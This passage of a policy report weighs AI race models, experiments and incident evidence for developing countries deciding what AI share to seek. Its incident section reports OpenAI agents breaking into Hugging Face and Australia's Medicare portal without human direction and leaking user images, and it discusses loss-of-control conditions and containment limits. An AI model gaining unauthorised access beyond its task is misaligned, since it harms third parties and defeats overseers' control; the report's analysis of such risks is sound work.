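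The model probably makes a pause look easier than it would be. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, perhaps for decades, and might never produce a safe system.

States in the model must also choose between full precautions and a full race. If they could choose any level of safety in between, a state that wouldn't risk a large cut in safety would often be tempted to make a small one. By the same formulas, two equal states would then keep a full pause only if C were at least 4, instead of 1.6, and the laggard 0.3 behind would need a C of at least 8.5, instead of 3.9. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, but they expect it to be attractive only under very specific conditions.

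They are hopeful about a moratorium because they think perceptions of C are rising. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 call for a six-month pause, a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and campaigns for a prohibition. The evidence is mostly about researchers and Americans, and doesn't establish what governments in Africa, Asia or Latin America believe.

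### When knowing the danger makes no difference

The finance researcher David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He argues that a competitor may fully understand the danger and race anyway, because it faces the same danger whether it leads or follows.

In his model, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can. The AI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it turns out safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, each state loses D. The follower gets a share S of the value. So the payoffs are

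- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger. The term with D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the state deploys whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the disaster.

For example, let I be 10, π be 0.5, S be 0 and D be 100. A state without a rival would deploy only if V were above 120, but a state with a rival deploys once V passes 20. At V = 50, the leader expects −35 and the follower −50, so each tries to go first even though both expect to be worse off than if nobody deployed. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −485 and −500, and leading is still better by 15. A state without a rival would now deploy only if V were above 1,020. Between 20 and 1,020, competitors deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

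Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. But waiting doesn't protect anyone in Tan's race, so he predicts that even a serious but survivable AI disaster would fail to slow the competitors down.

The two models differ in what they assume happens when a state holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys instead, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so holding back gives away the prize and prevents nothing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, holding back can prevent a disaster, because the rival may pause too or the cautious state may win anyway. But even in their model, holding back prevents nothing in the 31.8 races that pass to a racing rival. If a paused state could never beat a racing one, no value of C would make it pause alone, as Tan says. Reducing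 luck moves the model in that direction. Lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the value of C needed for a state to pause alone against an equal rival from 8.9 to about 53.

Tan's assumption fits the last days of a close race better than the years before it, and he says he is modelling a race already under way. It is less convincing for a government deciding whether to start a frontier programme. Even if others will build the AI anyway, that government's entry could add danger by changing how soon the leaders deploy or how careful they are, and the models of an extra competitor give good reason to think it would.

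Belief in the danger can even speed up a race. Suppose a competitor thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.50 and its rival's with probability 0.45. Going first then seems to reduce the risk to the world, so Tan adds a "saviour premium" of D × (0.50 − 0.45) to its value. In the example with D at 100, the premium is 5, and the competitor deploys once V passes 10 instead of 20. At a D of 200, it would deploy an AI worth nothing to stop its rival. Two competitors can each believe that they are the safer one, though at most one of them can be right. A developing country that distrusts both American and Chinese companies could persuade itself to start a frontier programme in the same way, and more severe warnings about AI would strengthen its case.

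Tan's remedies change the payoffs instead of the beliefs. If the follower gets half the value, nobody gains by going first. In the example with D at 100, a share of about 45 per cent is enough to make competitors wait until deployment is jointly worthwhile. He also proposes a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Ideally the deposit would be twice D. For a global disaster, that is more than any state could pay, but he thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

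### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the small game between A and B, a competitor races even if it is sure that its rival will pause. In a trust dilemma, it would rather pause if its rival does, and it races only because it fears that the rival won't. The small game became a trust dilemma once a careless win was dangerous enough. A trust dilemma is much easier to solve because inspections and reliable promises can be enough, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties or rewards.

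*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. The paper argues that, on the same assumptions, a race could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control, or undermine liberal democracy, so a state that cares most about survival should prefer cooperation. This argument is persuasive only to a government that already considers those dangers large. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states with W = 1 face a trust dilemma if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and a plain race if C is below 1.6.

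RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published two models that allow both readings. In the first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. When the first mover's advantage is larger than the perceived downsides of acceleration, they tend to accelerate. When it is smaller, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still end up racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks alike, so their model can't include a contender that underrates the danger. But they conclude that the incentive to accelerate will last until countries coordinate on the basis of "common knowledge" of the global risks, meaning that each country knows the risks and knows that the others know them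 too.

The second RAND model, from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. These risks could create conditions for cooperation in support of nonproliferation. This matters to countries without frontier AI because if the leaders in AI come to agree about the danger, they may also agree to keep the technology from everyone else.

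Competitors may also restrain themselves without caring about anyone but themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster. A leader that slows down to let safety research catch up really does make the world safer, which isn't possible in Tan's model. Let α be how fast a firm's profits grow as its own AI improves, β how fast they shrink as its rival's improves, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. Then:

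- if the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium
- if it is between that and (1 − g)α, both restraint and constant racing are equilibria
- if it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint is.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. Two firms level with safety research would each get 0.40 by keeping pace with it and 0.345 by racing. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races also gets 0.345 by racing, but only 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. It therefore races, although both firms would prefer restraint.

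The firms in this model know the hazard. A firm that mistook a hazard of 0.9 for 0.4 would see no reason for restraint, and its rival might then have no reason for it either. Secrecy can also break down restraint at hazard levels where it would otherwise hold. If firms can hide their progress for long enough, a cheat can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can't start again, high risk makes each firm want to stop if and only if its rival stops. When the firms can't observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first.

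The benefit of an agreement also depends on how large the danger is. For a race between three companies, Gan compares a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe with a 25 per cent chance. A common rule that slowed all three would reduce the 75 per cent chance to 5.8 per cent and the 25 per cent chance to 3.8 per cent. A government that believes the lower starting figure would expect the agreement to cut the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, so it would presumably give up less to get it.

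### Races with people and language models

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave. About 340 people played in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied split it.

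Unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner would lose everything, including the prize. A player who always chose unsafe development reached the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The table illustrates what a player could expect from a nine-round race, the average length, if each player made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only this player unsafe | Both unsafe | Only this player safe |
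|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 60 and 90 per cent, this looks like a trust dilemma, but players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe round out of nine wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10 per cent, even in the most dangerous group, and is worth about 99 points. A small cut in safety benefits the player here, as it does in the moratorium model when states can choose any level.

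Domingos and Han had expected people facing a higher maximum risk to play more safely. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and people often chose unsafe development in both. A separate test of how much risk each person liked to take didn't predict their choices either. The researchers had registered both comparisons in advance.

The researchers later looked for other explanations, and the clearest was the opponent's last move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, being a step further ahead cut a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and depended on which other variables the analysis included. The effect disappeared for players who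 had just made an unsafe choice themselves.

Tan's argument can't explain people's indifference to the higher risk, although the result appears to support him. His argument depends on a disaster that hits both competitors, whereas the risk in this experiment fell only on the winner who had taken it. People may have ignored the risk because they found it hard to work out. A government would have advisers and more time, but it would also have to act on a danger that nobody can state as a percentage.

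Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models. Telling a model to act as the boldest executive described, rather than the most cautious, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

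The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time. But it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. If a government used language models to rehearse an AI race, the results might therefore reflect its own instructions more than how its rivals would behave.

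Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of OpenAI's small models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs and instructions changed too, so the researchers don't claim to have measured the effect of adding a player. The experiment with people had only two players per race, so it offers no evidence on whether a third would make them less careful.

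## What to find out about the danger before asking

Nobody can give a government a reliable figure for the chance of disaster. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on the subject, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which gives neither a probability nor a date for a severe loss of control. A ministry that wants to know that figure before it decides will wait a long time. But it can find out what the systems can do, what has already gone wrong, who at home would be hurt, and how much of the harm anyone could contain.

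### What the systems can do

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model for dangerous abilities and what it found. System cards have the most detail, but the developer chooses the tests and writes up the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests on leading models and publishes some of the findings. A ministry without specialists should probably start with the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover that summer's developments.

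The UN panel is slower but has members from every region. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, after a preliminary one in July. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel could give governments a common body of evidence, but only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

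Test scores cover only part of what a ministry needs to know. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Capability tests mostly measure the second. The panel's brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, distinguishes this danger from ordinary mistakes. Models usually misunderstand questions less often as they improve, but an agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks in many steps) that pursues the wrong goal may do more damage as it improves, because it plans better. So a minister shouldn't assume that a newer model will fix the problem.

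Outside checks have limits too. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

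### What has already gone wrong

During cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, an American firm that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and found no evidence of changes to its public models.

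In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The portal held aggregate figures, not patients' histories or bank details, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records.

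Australia doesn't build frontier AI, so its experience is a useful guide for other countries that don't. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws a timeline from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The approximate delays, in Australian time, were as follows.

| Who knew | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently nobody | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
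| OpenAI | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| OpenAI, and the agency that runs the portal | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Senior officials as well, but not the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

A right to prompt notice could have removed most of the 29 days. It would have done nothing about the first 54, when neither OpenAI nor the Australian government seems to have noticed the breach. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also ask why government systems had missed it.)

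The nine days were partly OpenAI's fault and partly Australia's. OpenAI wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear. This happened in a rich country whose agency has a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre, so a health ministry with two IT staff might never have opened the email.

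Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since admitted it handled its response badly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice of breaches and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, in Australia and elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also offers to help Australia work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

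Kwon flew to Sydney within two weeks of the public announcement. Few developing countries could count on that much attention, so they have more reason than Australia to get a written right to be notified. The right should apply as soon as a developer suspects a breach, because confirming one can take weeks. The agreement should also name the office that receives the notice. A country doesn't need its own AI for any of this, and the arrangement doesn't intensify the race to build AI.

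Companies can't always warn the people whose data their AI agents leak. In September, OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The company would not say whether the images showed real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). It had removed identifying details before using the images for training, so it could not work out which users to warn (Sözcü, *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*). Those users could be in any country where people use ChatGPT.

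By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. A ministry could start by asking the four companies whether anyone in its country was affected. It could also ask its own lawyers whether the existing law against breaking into computers covers an agent that no human directed. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing the laws they have before writing new ones.

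The UN panel points out that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for countries to share their incident reports.

### Who would be hurt at home

Some harms are already here. UN News (2026) lists sexually explicit deepfakes, convincing disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and mental health crises among the dangers that worry experts. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives the fullest account from a Southern perspective of the dangers of more capable systems. It discusses AI that does economically valuable thinking at least as well as people, which the researchers expected within five to ten years.

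The loss of export income from cheap labour is the most familiar of the six risks, but war may be the most urgent. Africa alone had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020, and a country doesn't need to build AI weapons to suffer from them. Foreign governments have already been accused of supplying drones to the warring factions in Sudan. Armed groups could also smuggle in weapons or adapt commercial products, and prices will probably fall.

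The third risk they describe is lasting repression. AI makes surveillance and censorship cheap, and it is less likely than a soldier to disobey an order out of conscience. Many Southern countries have weak courts and no working data protection law, and Abungu and colleagues cite reports that Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to watch journalists and opponents. A ministry is badly placed to judge this risk because its own government may be the danger, and an opposition politician could see its demand for computing power very differently.

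Another danger is manipulation. Surveys found more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries, and adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66 per cent in 2020, compared with 89 per cent worldwide. Abungu and colleagues infer that people in these places would be easier to manipulate. They rely partly on a study that linked schooling to disbelief in scientific misinformation, so applying its finding to AI is a guess.

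They also fear that Western values built into AI will displace local ones. Developers train models mostly on text from the internet, then adjust them to suit human raters or written principles. One study they cite found that this adjustment helped make the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo far more secular than its predecessor's. They doubt that further training on local data changes a model's basic outlook. If they are right, adapting foreign models, as the World Bank recommends, would not give India or Kenya a model that reflects local values.

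The last risk is mass death from AI that nobody controls. The deaths would not be limited to the South, but Abungu and colleagues consider it especially unjust if technology that mainly benefits rich countries kills people in poor ones.

The paper explains how each harm could happen but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Some weaknesses may protect a country for a while. For example, an AI agent can't hack into records that a clinic keeps on paper. But the same governments are trying to get those clinics online, partly so that they can use AI.

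### Whether resilience should come first

People who work on AI policy often say that some dangerous models will spread whatever regulators do, and that societies should prepare to withstand them. Preparing requires secure hospitals and power grids, disease surveillance, and officials who know whom to call. A rich country might manage this by 2030, but many poor ones won't. If an attack shuts down the grid in a country with few electrical engineers, the power stays off longer. A developer that releases a model because American institutions can cope with it also exposes countries whose institutions can't.

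A poor country gains little protection by waiting to ask for more AI until it has built up its defences. People elsewhere can use an openly released model to attack its banks, whether or not its government has asked for a share. The country can also copy some defences quickly, as airports around the world did with new security procedures after 2001. It could buy others, but it would then rely more on foreign companies. Defences that depend on trust in institutions can take a generation to build.

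A country should build resilience before making a demand that would bring in a new danger, for example by letting AI agents run its payment system. Waiting to ask for a seat in negotiations or cheaper translation software would protect nobody. Local preparation also doesn't help against a disaster that ruins everyone.

### What anyone could contain

A government has most control over the systems it installs itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control by severity and duration, from deviations people can correct to ones that may be permanent. Besides work on the models themselves, it recommends limiting where a system operates, which tools it can reach and what it is permitted to do. A pensions office could apply all three limits to software it didn't write. It might let an agent draft letters but not send money, and keep staff who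 can do the work if someone has to switch the agent off.

Keeping foreign AI out is much harder. Abungu and colleagues note that people can get around internet blocks with virtual private networks, and that even China's firewall doesn't stop everyone. The data centres that run a harmful system may be in another country, beyond the reach of local law. Abungu and colleagues conclude that developing countries should try to influence highly capable AI while companies are still building it, through expert study groups and coalitions that pressure the companies and their governments.

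Nobody can recall model weights after publication. This matters more as open models improve, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. When someone runs such a model on their own hardware, no developer is monitoring it, so a right to notification is useless.

Containing the leading AI systems depends mainly on two governments. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind these systems, much as the campaigners in Geneva claimed. A developing country can't slow the systems down alone, but it can ask both governments what they would do if a system escaped control, and whom they would tell.

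### Who would do the checking

Few developing countries have a public body that can test a frontier model. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, which works through universities and other research organisations. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, though it had no institute at the time. Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. They may have overlooked Brazil, whose data protection authority made Meta suspend AI training on Brazilians' posts in July 2024. Still, there is a general shortage of experts and money.

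The UN launched a network for AI capacity-building in July 2026. "Capacity" can mean many things, so a government that joins should find out whether anyone in the network will teach its staff to test models.

A small team can do useful work without training a model. It can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Swahili as in English, or whether a diagnostic tool works in a rural clinic's lighting. Developers in California may never have tested either. The team can also read system cards and respond when a company reports a breach. It needs the right to be told about breaches, because Australia's institute had to wait nine days to learn of one.

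### Whether talk of catastrophe is a pretext

To many people in developing countries, warnings about AI sound like earlier warnings from rich countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons, while nearly every other country promised never to acquire any. Countries that grew rich on coal now ask others to burn less of it. The economist Ha-Joon Chang accused rich countries of "kicking away the ladder" when they told poor ones not to use the trade protection that had helped them industrialise. AI safety could easily become another reason for keeping the leading countries ahead.

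The companies' interests fit this suspicion. A licence or an audit that OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford could ruin a newcomer in Lagos. OpenAI's warning about open-source models may well be true, but it would also help the company argue for restricting competing free models, which poor countries rely on. The race models are easiest to use against a country that hasn't started an AI programme, because it has none to defend. Talk of extinction can also take attention away from fraud and deepfakes, which hurt people now.

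Some members of the UN panel also dislike the way people talk about catastrophe. At its September event, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, complained that AI risk is always described as either the end of everything or nothing much (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026)). Some of those raising the alarm believed in the danger long before the recent evidence. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has ranked this danger as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* says that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, though the organisation concedes that the incidents of 2026 did no significant damage.

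However, a bad motive doesn't make a warning false. The agents did get into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and OpenAI gained little by admitting it. The company later paused training of its most capable models after another incident in September, which was probably too expensive to do just for show.

The incumbents also disagree with one another. Barral, who works for one of them, argued against fear. The American government, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading companies, opposed the UN panel. The General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, while Russia and China voted in favour (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). The American vote doesn't fit well with a plan to hold poor countries back by frightening them, but it doesn't prove good intentions, since the United States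 can restrict chip exports without the UN's help.

The warnings come from the South as well as the North. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, where three of his paper's five authors have done research, and he and his co-authors want Southern governments to take the most capable AI more seriously. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres told the Delhi summit that science-based governance does not slow progress and could help to share it more widely. His statement was a hope rather than a finding, and the countries that heard it are entitled to ask for a share of that progress.

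The objection is a much stronger argument against some remedies than against the claim that the danger is real. A ministry can accept that agents are hard to control and still refuse a rule that would bind only latecomers. It should ask whether the rule restrains the leaders first, and what its own country gets in return. A limit on training models beyond today's frontier would have almost no effect on Nigeria at present, while a ban on selling it ordinary chips would harm it considerably and do little about the systems that escaped control in 2026.

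### How much knowledge is enough

A government that waits until it fully understands the danger will never ask for anything. Experts still disagree, the systems change every few months, and the terms may be settled while it waits. The International AI Safety Report describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may prove unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave a society exposed. Bengio suggests separating what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. Scientists know that agents have broken into outside systems, but they can only extrapolate that agents will one day escape control for good.

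A ministry knows enough when nothing it could still learn would change its choice. For example, the country that could get thirty times today's income instead of ten times can accept about 0.42 percentage points of added risk at an L of 100. If every credible estimate of the risk its demand would add is below 0.3 points, it can go ahead, and if every estimate is above 1 point, it should drop the idea.

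Now suppose the demand is equally likely to add 0.1 or 2 points of risk. The average is 1.05 points, so the country shouldn't ask yet. An inquiry that could settle which figure is right would be worth waiting for, unless the delay used up more than about three quarters of the gain. If a demand adds no risk, the same inquiry would only delay it.

The seven forms of share therefore need very different amounts of homework.

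| Demand | What to know first |
|---|---|
| A say in the rules | Which harms matter most at home |
| Use of models | How the model fails in local languages and conditions, and who reports a breach |
| Model weights | What the model can do once someone removes its safeguards |
| Computing power | Who will use it, and whether it could train a frontier model |
| A frontier programme | How the leaders would react, and whether the country could control what it built |
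| Money or ownership | Who would control the money, and whether any would go into the race |
| Safety knowledge | Nothing, since this is how a country finds out the rest |

A government that has only contracted to use a model can usually undo a mistake by cancelling the contract. Before asking for the weights, however, it has to know how dangerous they would be, including to neighbouring countries, since the files can cross a border in minutes.

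## Choosing which form of share to ask for

Before choosing a form of share, a government should ask whether that form creates a competitor near the front of the race, whether it makes the existing competitors less hostile, and what the country itself gets.

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production. A country can receive the resources that go into AI (computing power, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished systems, or part of the money AI generates. Their typology shows that a country's reasons for asking can conflict with safety. Cash helps a country that wants growth but does little for one that wants control over its own technology. That country needs resources, which are the riskiest thing to share. Sharing can give powerful systems to people who would misuse them, and it can add competitors at the frontier of AI development. Dennis and colleagues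 think either harm could outweigh the benefits.

### A national frontier programme

A frontier programme is the only form of share meant to create a new competitor, and it is also the most expensive. According to figures that Dennis and colleagues collected, OpenAI used an estimated $78 million of computing to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and Google spent about $191 million on Gemini Ultra. They also cite a 2024 forecast that a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. A programme must also pay for failed experiments, a data centre and staff, and a top researcher can earn more than $1 million a year.

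A newcomer would have to compete for chips and staff with companies like Anthropic, which was worth about $1.4 trillion at its listing price in November 2026. By comparison, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners pledged about $100 million in 2023 for AI development across Africa.

India, Brazil or Indonesia could probably raise a few billion dollars. But the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries, and skilled people leave. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there.

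Falling costs help a country that is content to follow. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper every two years. If that continues, a country that can spend 1/k of what the leaders spend can train the leaders' model 2 × log₁₀(k) years after they do. With a tenth of the money, it is two years late, and with a hundredth, four. (This assumes that it also learns the leaders' methods, which they increasingly keep secret.)

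No developing country is likely to get close to the AI frontier on its own, though a large one might follow a few years behind. At that distance it adds little competitive pressure, provided everyone can see how far behind it is. But it also gains little that it couldn't get more cheaply by adapting someone else's model. It would gain much more by catching up, but its effort would then also become dangerous.

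### A joint programme

Several governments could instead share one programme. Proposals differ mainly in whether that programme would join the race to build advanced AI, replace it, or only buy from the competitors.

The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe could buy, develop or distribute advanced AI. As a buyer, it would resemble Gavi, the international partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. It could pay leading developers for access, adapt their models to neglected languages and resell them at fair prices without adding a competitor.

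An organisation that trained frontier models itself would be another competitor, though it might calm the race. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make falling behind less disastrous for a state. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of competitors. Adding a third competitor therefore leaves the risk unchanged only if it cuts everyone's enmity by a third, which is a lot to expect of an organisation that would take years to set up. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access to AI alone would do much for poor countries that lack the schools, infrastructure and local businesses to use it.

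*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes replacing the race to build advanced AI with a single secure international facility, the only place in the world allowed to build it. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The facility would first work on narrow scientific problems, such as developing new medicines, and would move on to general systems only if it could make them safe. All members would share the results.

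A single developer would have no rival to outrun, so this proposal would reduce racing more than any other. But a developing country would have to give up its right to build advanced AI in exchange for a promise. Membership would be open to all, though Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require restricting the most advanced research to a smaller group. They don't address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible, and it doesn't look feasible in late 2026, with the United States rejecting global governance of AI development.

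A less demanding model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States set up Intelsat in 1964 with Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries. Members invested capital and paid for what they used. They got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the inventions and the right to own their ground stations.

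Votes depended on use. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, while all later members together could hold at most 17 per cent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which the United States could always have got from the other founders without any later member. Even with the American share at its minimum and the later members' share at its maximum, the other founders would have held 32.5 per cent.

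The terms improved in 1973, when a new agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent and created an assembly with one vote per country. Intelsat also couldn't charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when competitors forced prices down in the rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. Because of this, the richer members eventually stopped supporting Intelsat, and they privatised it in 2001.

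The United States could have built the Intelsat satellites alone. It invited other countries largely to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and it lost interest when the Cold War ended. Forethought concedes that the stakes and the military uses are greater with AI. In a later Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Intelsat's Soviet rival was small. If it had been strong, Intelsat would have been one more competitor, which is how a joint AI project that left China out would start.

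### Computing power

When a country hosts a foreign company's data centre, in most cases the company controls the computing power and decides how to use it, even if a minister presents it as the country's own. The country gets construction work, some permanent jobs and perhaps tax. Hosting strengthens an existing competitor in the AI race rather than adding a new one, which may lower the risk if the company is in the lead and raise it if the company is second. Few host governments are likely to have considered whether they are helping the leader or the runner-up.

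Controlling the chips is worth more. Universities, hospitals and start-ups can use them to adapt, run and test models. Dennis and colleagues suggest shared pools of chips, like the European physics laboratory CERN, or subsidies for renting chips over the internet. Rented time is easy to increase when demand grows, but the provider can take it away.

A modest pool is unlikely to become a frontier programme. Suppose a country has 1,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. It would need about 29 days to reach the 10²⁴ operations that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed as a limit in 2023. If a frontier model takes a hundred times as many operations, the same chips would need about eight years, and the model would be obsolete by then. With 100,000 chips, the country could train it in a month, and other governments would have good reason to ask what it was doing.

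The company that runs the pool could check what kinds of jobs run on it and report any large training run. This would reassure the leaders without stopping a hospital from using the chips. But it would also let foreigners watch a country's research, which conflicts with the independence many governments hope to gain from computing power. A regional pool that its members supervise jointly might be easier to accept, though outsiders would have to trust it.

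Chips are also of little use without skilled people, electricity and data. A government that spends its whole budget on chips could have nobody who knows how to use them. Making chips is harder still. Dennis and colleagues think most developing countries would do better to seek work in packaging and assembling chips, or in building and running data centres, than to start manufacturing from nothing.

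### Model weights

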